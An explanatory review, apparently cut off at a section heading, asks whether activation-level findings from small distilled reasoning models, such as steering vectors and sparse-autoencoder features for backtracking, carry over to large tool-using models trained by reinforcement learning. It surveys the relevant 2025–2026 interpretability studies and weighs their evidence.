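# Do activation findings from small distilled reasoning models hold for tool-using models trained by reinforcement learning?

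## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. As it writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, try to infer from activations what the model is doing, such as whether it is about to abandon an approach or how uncertain it is. Much of this work on reasoning has used small models that learned to reason by imitating the writing of a larger one. The agents that companies deploy are often much larger, learned partly from rewards for getting results, and use tools such as search engines and code interpreters while they reason. It is unclear how far findings about the small models hold for these agents.

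In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning behaviours in three models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This model has 8 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. Given a mathematics problem, it writes a chain of reasoning, in which it may write "Wait" and redo a step, and then answers. All the text after the question comes from the model. The researchers gave their models 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, and cut each response off at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

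One example of a tool-using model is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model from 2025 that is no longer near the frontier but whose training is publicly documented. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training stage in which the model calls tools over several turns and receives real results from the environment. An agent of this kind reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, and uses the result in its next round of reasoning.

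The two kinds of model differ in how they learned to reason, their size, how many turns they take, and whether outside text interrupts their reasoning. A finding could hold under one of these changes and fail under another, and if an experiment changes all four at once, we cannot tell which one mattered.

### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a response of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 activations. The individual numbers in an activation rarely have an obvious meaning by themselves.

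The simplest way to study what activations represent is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A researcher collects activations from sentences where the model backtracks (drops its current approach and tries another) and from sentences where it does not, then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is high for activations $a$ from the first group and low for the rest. If the probe also works on text not used for fitting, the activations contain information about backtracking. But the model may not use that information, or the probe may depend on something that merely accompanies backtracking, such as the word "wait".

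Testing for influence takes an intervention. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations during generation, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The usual recipe is the difference of means:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} a_j$$

Here $D_+$ is a set of examples that show the behaviour, $D_-$ is a comparison set, and $a_i$ is the activation for example $i$. If activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) in the comparison set, the steering vector would be (2, 0). The researcher adds a multiple of $u$ to the residual stream at some layer and checks how the generated text changes. If adding the vector increases backtracking and subtracting it reduces backtracking, that is evidence that the direction has a causal effect.

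Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences. They included the token just before each labelled stretch to capture the point where the model switches to the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. For $D_-$ they used the whole dataset, a common choice when no matched counterexamples exist. The vector therefore depends on what else the dataset contains, and when traces include tool outputs, researchers have to decide whether text the model did not write belongs in the average.

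Probes and steering vectors both start from a behaviour that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a name to begin with. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary:

$$a \approx \sum_k f_k(a)\, d_k, \qquad \text{with nearly all } f_k(a) = 0$$

Each $d_k$ is the direction for feature $k$, and $f_k(a)$ is how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary usually holds many more features than the vector has entries. A researcher then reads the passages where a feature is active and tries to say what they have in common.

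A crosscoder applies the same idea to two or more models at once. The models process the same text, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from one shared set of feature strengths, but each feature has its own direction in each model. With two models, a feature is shared if it has a sizeable direction in both, and appears specific to the second if its direction in the first is close to zero. This makes crosscoders useful for comparing a model before and after training.

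### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

All the models discussed here start as base models, which are networks trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text but not yet trained for reasoning, chat or tools. Their later training differs from model to model.

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes solutions and another model (the student) learns to reproduce them. With $x$ the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the teacher's text, the standard loss that training reduces is

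$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The "Wait" that opens a correction contributes to this sum in the same way as the digits of the final answer. The loss doesn't depend on whether the correction helped. The student doesn't attempt problems itself, so its own success or failure can't affect the loss.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning reverses this. The model writes its own attempts, and the reward depends on whether the result is right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer, which a program checks against a reference or by running test cases, and for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages by comparing each attempt with the rest of its group:

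$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and 4 of them are right. The right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Two further parts of the objective limit how far a single update can go and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. The reward has no term for backtracking, so backtracking becomes more common only if it appears more often in successful attempts or accompanies something else that does. It evidently became more common in DeepSeek's purest reinforcement learning experiment, where words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over training.

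A student and a reward-trained model can therefore write very similar text after quite different training. We cannot tell from the text whether they also compute it in a similar way, which is why we look at activations.

### The DeepSeek-R1 family

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the family in January 2025. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. For each token, a router selects a few of the model's many subnetworks, so the model uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. The six students have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token.

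The teacher's training alternated between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues first made DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. It reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, they started with supervised training on a few thousand readable examples, derived largely from R1-Zero's traces, and then applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting checkpoint to generate solutions to a large set of problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 samples. They added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and similar tasks, for a total of roughly 800,000. After supervised training on that set, they ran a last reinforcement-learning stage of 1,700 steps, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the final 400.

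The students were trained on the 800,000 samples and received no further training. Guo and colleagues left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do by itself, though they thought adding it could improve the students substantially.

The usual summary, that the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and the students were not, is correct but incomplete, because the students imitated text from a checkpoint that reinforcement learning had already shaped. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning acted directly on the finished teacher's weights. Guo and colleagues state in their list of training settings that the second round of supervised training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If so, the earlier reinforcement learning reached R1 through its data, as it reached the students, and only the last 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning changed R1's weights directly.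 The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since revised to cover R1, instead describes the supervised round as continuing from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. DeepSeek's own account seems more authoritative. If it is right, R1 and its students differ less in training method than the usual summary suggests.

The teacher, R1, is not an agent either. Guo and colleagues list its inability to use tools such as search engines and calculators as a limitation. The 800,000 samples are nearly all single-turn, and about half are mathematics. Comparing R1 with its students can therefore show something about the effects of size and training method, but very little about tool use.

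The students became the usual subjects mainly because they were convenient. Reading or altering activations requires the model's weights, and DeepSeek published the students' weights. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one graphics card, whereas Guo and colleagues' example for running R1 uses 16 data-centre GPUs. The models the students started from are also public, so researchers can compare them before and after distillation. DeepSeek also recommended the students as a resource for understanding the mechanisms behind long chains of reasoning.

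Anyone who wanted a capable small reasoning model in early 2025 had good reason to distil one, because there were few strong alternatives at that size. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful gains on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A later run on a different 7-billion-parameter model did better, scoring 22.3% on the 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. At 32 billion parameters, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%, and a distilled one scored 72.6%.

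### How the other models learned to reason

The Qwen Team came to a similar view and distilled its smaller models, using about a tenth of the GPU hours of its full procedure. One of these models is Qwen3-8B, which appears in several activation studies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) states that Qwen3-8B skipped all the reinforcement-learning stages that its teacher went through. The Qwen Team doesn't put it in those words, but it lists Qwen3-8B among six models that received "strong-to-weak distillation" instead of the four-stage procedure used for the flagship.

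That distillation differed from DeepSeek's. In the first phase, Qwen3-8B imitated text from larger models, as the R1 students did. In the second, it wrote its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a larger Qwen3 model on the same text. It therefore learned from its own writing, as in reinforcement learning, but the target was the larger model's probabilities, with no reward for a right answer. Results on Qwen3-8B and on an R1 student are both results on "distilled models", despite this difference in training.

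The flagship serves as the contrasting case, but it was also trained partly by imitation. Its reasoning training began with imitating selected solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems followed, and the flagship's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps. The next stage mixed in ordinary responses without reasoning, and the last applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use.

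Three further models matter because they were trained directly with reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero is an open replication of the R1-Zero approach on Qwen2.5 base models. QwQ-32B came out in 2025 with a post that *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cites as "QwQ-32B: Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning". GPT-OSS is a series of open-weight models from OpenAI. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter version was trained with reinforcement-learning techniques from the same family as those used for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It also went through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies, first on supervised examples and then with rewards from a judge model.

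| Model | Parameters | Starting model | Supervised training on written reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B, 37B active | DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | Yes, for correctness and format |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B, 37B active | DeepSeek-V3-Base | A few thousand examples, later about 800,000 samples | Two stages, the second with preference and safety rewards |
| R1 distilled students | 1.5B to 70B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | The same 800,000 samples | None |
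| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Up to 32B | Qwen2.5 base models | None | Yes, for correctness |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | A Qwen2.5 model | A brief initial stage | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B, 22B active | Its own base model | Selected solutions by QwQ-32B | Two stages, the second including tool use |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | Its own base model | Teacher text, then teacher probabilities on its own text | None listed |
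| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B, mixture of experts | Base version not released | Includes reasoning about safety policies | Yes |

The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen students began as Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised for mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter student began as an instruction-tuned Llama, so comparing it with its starting model is not strictly a comparison with a base model.

### A trace with two tool calls

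A trace is the full record of one run. For an R1 student working on a mathematics problem it consists of a question, a stretch of reasoning and an answer. An agent's trace has more parts and more than one author. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a test of some date-handling code fails:

| Part | Source of the text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | User | Find the cause of the failing test and repair it |
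| 2. Reasoning | Model | The fault may lie in the code or in the test, and running the test should narrow it down |
| 3. Tool call | Model | Run the test |
| 4. Tool output | Test program | An error: the code has read a date as having month 25 |
| 5. Reasoning | Model | The code must be swapping day and month; wait, the test may be the one with the wrong order |
| 6. Tool call | Model | Open the project's specification |
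| 7. Tool output | File system | The specification puts the day first |
| 8. Reasoning | Model | The test is right, so the code needs changing |
| 9. Answer | Model | The cause and the repair |

The model computes activations for all nine parts, including parts 4 and 7, which it did not write. Training commonly leaves such text out of the loss, but everything the model writes afterward can depend on it. A researcher who averages activations over the whole trace mixes those from the model's own reasoning with those from an error message.

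Part 5 raises a different difficulty because the model changes course just after new information arrives. An annotator would probably label the sentence as backtracking. A student that stops in the middle of a calculation to redo a step has only its own earlier text to work from, yet the two sentences may look the same. Testing whether one direction in the activations underlies both requires more than mathematics traces.

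### Three senses of transfer

People who say that a finding "transfers" to another model can mean quite different things by it.

Method transfer, the least demanding sense, means that a researcher repeats the same procedure on a new model and finds a comparable probe or vector there. Venhoff and colleagues give an example within the R1 family. They used the same procedure to compute a separate backtracking vector for each of three students, at layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, layer 17 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Method transfer also requires a check that the vector affects behaviour, since a difference of means yields a vector for any two sets of activations whose averages differ.

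Vector transfer means that a probe or vector taken from one model or context works in another. This usually fails between models of different sizes because their activations have different lengths. The Llama student's activations have 4,096 numbers and DeepSeek-R1's have 7,168, so a vector from one can't be added to the activations of the other. A researcher could train a translation between the two spaces, but the experiment would then test the translation along with the vector. Equal width does not guarantee success either, because nothing makes the same coordinates mean the same thing in two models trained separately from scratch. The fair tests of vector transfer are between a base model and a model trained further from it, or within one model across contexts, such as from a short prompt to a long run with tools.

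Mechanism transfer means that the same explanation of how a behaviour arises is true of both models. For example, the base model might already have had a direction for backtracking, with later training changing only when the model uses it. This explanation could be true of both an R1 student and a large agent even though their vectors are incompatible. It could also be true of only the student, even if the same procedure found a working vector in each model.

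The kind of transfer needed depends on the use. A developer who wants a monitor for a new agent needs only method transfer, provided they have labelled traces from that agent. Someone who uses experiments on an 8-billion-parameter student model to argue that a deployed agent's self-corrections reflect real checking needs mechanism transfer. A probe that works in both models would not establish mechanism transfer.

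## What activation studies of small distilled models found

Most of the findings considered here come from four 2025 studies of DeepSeek's distilled models. In each study, the researchers reported directions or features that affect behaviours such as backtracking. Even for these models, the evidence is stronger for some claims than for others.

### Steering four behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues chose their behaviours by reading. They compared 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers, and settled on six labels:

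- **Initialization:** the model rephrases the task and gives its first thoughts.
- **Deduction:** it draws a conclusion from its current approach.
- **Adding knowledge:** it brings in facts it recalls.
- **Example testing:** it tries an example or scenario to check a hypothesis.
- **Uncertainty estimation:** it states how sure or unsure it is.
- **Backtracking:** it changes its approach.

GPT-4o then divided each chain into labelled segments, splitting a sentence if it mixed two behaviours. In a chain about a riddle whose answer is "a map", it labelled "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty and a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking.

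The researchers ran five students and five ordinary models of similar sizes on 100 tasks to see which behaviours differed. The students averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models 14.4. A larger share of the students' sentences showed backtracking, uncertainty or example testing, and a smaller share added knowledge. Initialization and deduction took up similar shares in both groups, so the researchers left them out of the steering experiments.

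For each of the other four behaviours, they computed a difference-of-means vector at every layer, using up to ten tokens from each labelled stretch. They rescaled the vectors to the length of the average activation so that no behaviour got a stronger push just because its vector was longer.

They then had to choose a layer. Adding each vector at each layer and rerunning the model on every labelled stretch would be slow, so they estimated the effect with a method called attribution patching:

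$$\Delta L \approx u_\ell \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_\ell}$$

Here $L$ is a measure computed from the model's next-token predictions, $u_\ell$ is the candidate vector at layer $\ell$, and the derivative measures how sensitive $L$ is to small changes in the activation $a_\ell$. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all layers. The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers. They were also high in the first layers of the Llama student, but the vectors there closely resembled the model's representations of particular tokens, so the researchers did not choose those layers. This procedure gave the backtracking layers mentioned earlier, and the layers for the other three behaviours were the same or at most five away.

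The test used 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. Venhoff and colleagues describe the direction of these changes in the text but show their size only in a chart, so the paper is better evidence that the vectors work than of how strongly they work. Measuring the share of tokens also can't show whether the extra backtracking caught any mistakes. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o mislabelled some passages.

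The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, while most other pairs had little in common. The researchers still regard the two behaviours as different mechanisms. The overlap makes sense if models often express doubt just before they backtrack, but it also means that steering one behaviour probably affects the other.

### Activity just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, started from a word and looked for the behaviours around it. They wanted to know which features, active at the token just before "wait", make the model more or less likely to write that word. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, at layer 15, and defined the contribution of feature $j$ as

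$$m_j = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

$M(x)$ is the total probability that the student assigns to all spellings of "wait" after the text $x$, and the second term is the same probability with feature $j$ switched off. If the probability is 0.30 normally and 0.22 without the feature, the feature contributes 0.08. Switching off every feature separately would take 32,768 extra runs per passage, so the researchers again estimated the contributions with attribution patching. They averaged the estimates over 620 passages that stop just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it.

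The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But" in passages where the model was backtracking. The suppressing features were more varied. One was active on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning, and another on the final answer to a mathematics problem.

The main steering experiment used a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. The researchers steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, which gave 1,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. Strengthening the suppressing features delayed the next "wait", as expected. Strengthening the promoting features was expected to bring the word forward, but delayed it slightly on average, which the researchers attribute to steering too hard. Many of these continuations ended up repeating "wait".

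Some suppressing features changed what the model wrote about. Feature 744 led it back to its initial approach, feature 188 produced repeated statements that it didn't know something, and feature 25929 produced stray recollections, including one about a study of the US government. Some of this text barely makes sense, so "reasoning pattern" seems too strong a term for it.

Troitskii and colleagues also tested steering with four features on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They sampled 100 problems on which the unsteered student had written "wait", and it had solved 81 of them. They steered only the first 100 tokens because steering whole responses damaged the text.

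| Feature strengthened | What it did in the primes problem | Correct out of 100 | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81 | |
| 188 | Expressed uncertainty | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Returned to the initial approach | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Recalled unrelated facts | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | Concluded | 61 | +45% |

The first three results are too close to the baseline to say that accuracy changed. The fourth is stronger evidence of a change. Strengthening feature 31748 made the model wrap up and answer in the primes problem, but on MATH-500 it led to 45% longer responses and 20 fewer correct answers. The interpretation the researchers drew from one problem therefore didn't hold on similar problems in the same model.

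### Features selected with ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied the same Llama student with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features at layer 19. They compared R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used much more often: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

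They checked whether these ten words matter by preventing the student from writing them. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, whereas banning the same number of randomly chosen words gave 48.6% on average. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, where banning the ten words lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for random words.

To find features connected with the words, they defined a score:

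$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

$\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the average strength of feature $i$ from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average strength everywhere else. $H_i$ is close to 1 if the feature responds about equally to all ten words and close to 0 if it responds to only one, so a feature that only detects "wait" should score low. The researchers took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the passages where each was active, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

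To test the causal effect of these features, the researchers strengthened them during generation by adding each feature's direction, multiplied by twice its highest observed activation. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. The researchers then tested the nine best, along with feature 3942, which shortened responses, on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They report that seven of the ten gave consistent improvements. The table shows four features, with accuracy by majority vote over four attempts and average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

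| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

I would not put much weight on the accuracy gains.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is a gain of four problems. The researchers picked nine of the features for their strong MATH-500 results, which inflates the gains on that benchmark, and they give no results for randomly chosen features. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the gains, since feature 61104 gave the best AIME result with slightly shorter traces. The effect on length is clearer. Feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning on all three benchmarks and feature 3942 shortened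 it.

Later work on the same student added some of the missing comparisons. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that strengthening a feature associated with surprise or realization in conversation doubled accuracy on a counting task. The comparison included randomly chosen features. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features by the words they push the model to write. This method was more precise than ReasonScore, but only 61% of the selected features controlled a reasoning strategy in the Llama student, and 52% in Qwen3-8B.

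Like probes, sparse autoencoder features may respond to words such as "wait" instead of the behaviour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that 45% to 90% of candidate reasoning features became active when a few tokens associated with them were inserted into text without reasoning.

### Features missing from the base model

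If distillation creates new features, findings about them may not apply to a model that learned to reason in another way. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for such features in the Qwen students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a crosscoder for each student and its base model, half on R1's traces in mathematics, science and code and half on general text. For each feature they compared the size of its direction in the two models:

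$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{distilled}} \rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{distilled}} \rVert}$$

This ratio, the normalized relative norm, is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one of equal size in both, and 1 for one found only in the student. Most features were close to 0.5. Some of those near 1 were active where the student's text showed doubt and self-correction, and others where it checked a calculation.

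Some features at the base-model end were also active in reasoning passages. Baek and Tegmark think these features only detect the word "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. That is plausible, but features at the other end could also just detect words.

They tested the features' influence by switching off those that had a ratio above 0.5 and were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But". The students' scores for writing those words dropped sharply, while the base models' scores barely changed. Part of this difference comes from how the features were selected, because a ratio above 0.5 means the feature's direction is larger in the student, so switching it off removes more there. The steering evidence consists of examples. Strengthening one feature made a student deliberate at length over 5 − 1, and strengthening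 another made it solve a number sequence with less rechecking.

The average ratio was highest for the 14-billion-parameter student, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger students may have more features of their own. But only the two smaller students started from Qwen2.5-Math, so size may not explain the higher ratio.

Galichin and colleagues studied the same question by training a sparse autoencoder on the base Llama model, then training it further on new activations. They counted each of their 46 features as present if the retrained autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

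| Activations used for training | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, general text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning traces | 4% |
| Student, general text | 0% |
| Student, reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

They conclude that most of the features emerge only after training for reasoning. The second row supports this, since few of the features appeared when the base model read the same kind of traces. But the method misses many features. Even in the most favourable condition, it recovered only 60% of those already known to exist in the student. The researchers acknowledge that it could also miss a feature whose direction rotated during training.

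Troitskii and colleagues' crosscoder results are more mixed. None of the 50 features that most promoted "wait" were unique to the base model, but a significant number were shared by the base and distilled models. They caution that this classification is imperfect. A shared feature could still have acquired a new role during distillation, a possibility relevant to Ward and colleagues' work on directions in the base model.

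### The models and texts behind these findings

The table helps check whether this literature rests on small distilled models and mathematics. It includes the studies above that steered or compared models, plus two more. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) steered the Llama student and two instruction-tuned models, and raised the student's accuracy by 3.34% and 4.80% on two mathematics datasets. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models, none of them an R1 student.

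| Study | Models | Parameters | Training method | Text domain | Tools or several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | R1 students (Llama, Qwen) | 1.5B, 8B, 14B | Distillation | Ten task categories | None reported |
| Troitskii and colleagues | R1 student (Llama) and its base | 8B | Distillation | Traces from the same ten categories; MATH-500 | None reported |
| Baek and Tegmark | R1 students (Qwen) and their bases | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | Distillation | Mathematics, science, code, general text | None reported |
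| Galichin and colleagues | R1 student (Llama) and its base | 8B | Distillation | Mathematics, science, code, puzzles, chat | Chat text in autoencoder training only |
| *Feature Extraction and Steering* | R1 student (Llama), Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 8B to 9B | Distillation; instruction tuning | Mathematics | None reported |
| *Societies of Thought*, steering experiment | R1 student (Llama) | 8B | Distillation | Counting task | None reported |
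| *Controllable LLM Reasoning* | R1 student (Llama), Qwen3-8B | 8B | Distillation, in two forms | Reasoning benchmarks, including finance | None reported |
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought* | Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | 0.6B to 70B | Mostly instruction tuning | Mathematics, science, logic | None reported |

The studies did mostly use small distilled models. Seven of the eight used a model distilled from R1, and six of those used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. Agreement among those six is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations because they all studied the same weights. Galichin and colleagues came closest to a check elsewhere. They briefly examined Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, another small reasoning model, and found features with similar activity, but reported no steering results for it.

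Not all of the studies used small distilled models. One of the six models in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought* has 70 billion parameters, and Venhoff and colleagues cite Hazra and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter R1. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks reasoning features while a model is trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Venhoff and colleagues left open whether their own results extend to models trained by reinforcement learning, such as QwQ.

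The tests covered more than mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues' ten categories include verbal logic, lateral thinking, causal reasoning and creative problem solving, and other studies used science, code or financial questions. In all of these tests, the model receives a self-contained question and then writes without interruption. Galichin and colleagues also used chat text, but only to train the autoencoder, in windows of 1,024 tokens, and their steering experiments used single benchmark questions.

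## The case for carry-over: reasoning directions inherited from the base model

Baek and Tegmark found that most features were about equally strong in distilled models and their base models, though some features in the distilled models had little counterpart in the base models. A behaviour that looks new may still depend on directions that the base model already had. If so, findings about distilled models should often carry over to tool-using models trained by reinforcement learning.

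During pretraining, a base model sees text in which people get stuck, doubt a result or correct themselves. Representing those situations helps it predict what comes next, so it probably has directions for them before reasoning training begins. That later training is short by comparison, and connecting an existing direction to a new behaviour should take less change than creating a new one. Reinforcement learning depends even more on what the base model already has, because it can only reward text that the model sometimes writes. Two models trained differently from the same base should therefore share these directions, and models from similar bases should have counterparts of them.

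### A base-model direction that makes the student backtrack

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Because the base model does not backtrack, they used the student's answers to 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the student backtracked. They then ran both models on these traces and computed a separate difference-of-means vector from each model's activations at layer 10. Each vector is the difference between the mean activation from 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking starts and the mean over the whole dataset. This window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. They chose it because vectors from there increased backtracking more than vectors from the backtracking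 itself. An early window also makes the vector less likely to represent only the word "wait", which has not yet appeared.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries would typically be within a few hundredths of zero. But the student is a further-trained copy of the base model, and both models read the same words, so their averages would probably be similar for many other properties too. Steering gives stronger evidence:

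| Vector computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Student | No backtracking | More backtracking, by a comparable amount |

Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed a direction the base model already had. They suggest that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently. For example, it might represent that the reasoning is going badly, and only the distilled model has learned to respond by backtracking. This would fit Galichin and colleagues' finding that few of the distilled model's reasoning features appear in the base model, since distillation could have created new features that respond to the existing direction.

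Adding any large vector might disturb the student enough to make it write "wait", so Ward and colleagues tried five other changes: adding random noise, adding the average activation, scaling up each activation, and adding vectors for deduction and for initialization. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of them. Noise also made the student backtrack somewhat more, and the researchers noticed that its text stayed coherent. Part of the student's response to the backtracking vector may therefore be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

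They also checked whether the vector directly promotes particular words by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. The base model's layer-10 vector did not promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the paper shows it only in charts and measures it by counting "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences flagged by a keyword search to be real backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest setting in that comparison. The researchers read flagged sentences themselves and counted about 83% as real backtracking, so GPT-4o may have been too strict.

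The direction is also a poor probe for backtracking. It is present through much of the trace, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the student sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. They describe the result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model and leave most of the mechanism unexplained.

The larger gap in the carry-over argument is that this experiment links a base model to a distilled model and involves no reinforcement learning. A model trained by reinforcement learning from the same base would probably still contain the direction, but it might have learned to backtrack in response to something else. Having the direction is not enough, since adding it to the base model produces no backtracking. A direct test would add the base model's vector to two models trained from that base, one by distillation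 and one by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's distilled model and Open-Reasoner-Zero are such a pair, both trained from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### Vectors trained by reward in a frozen model

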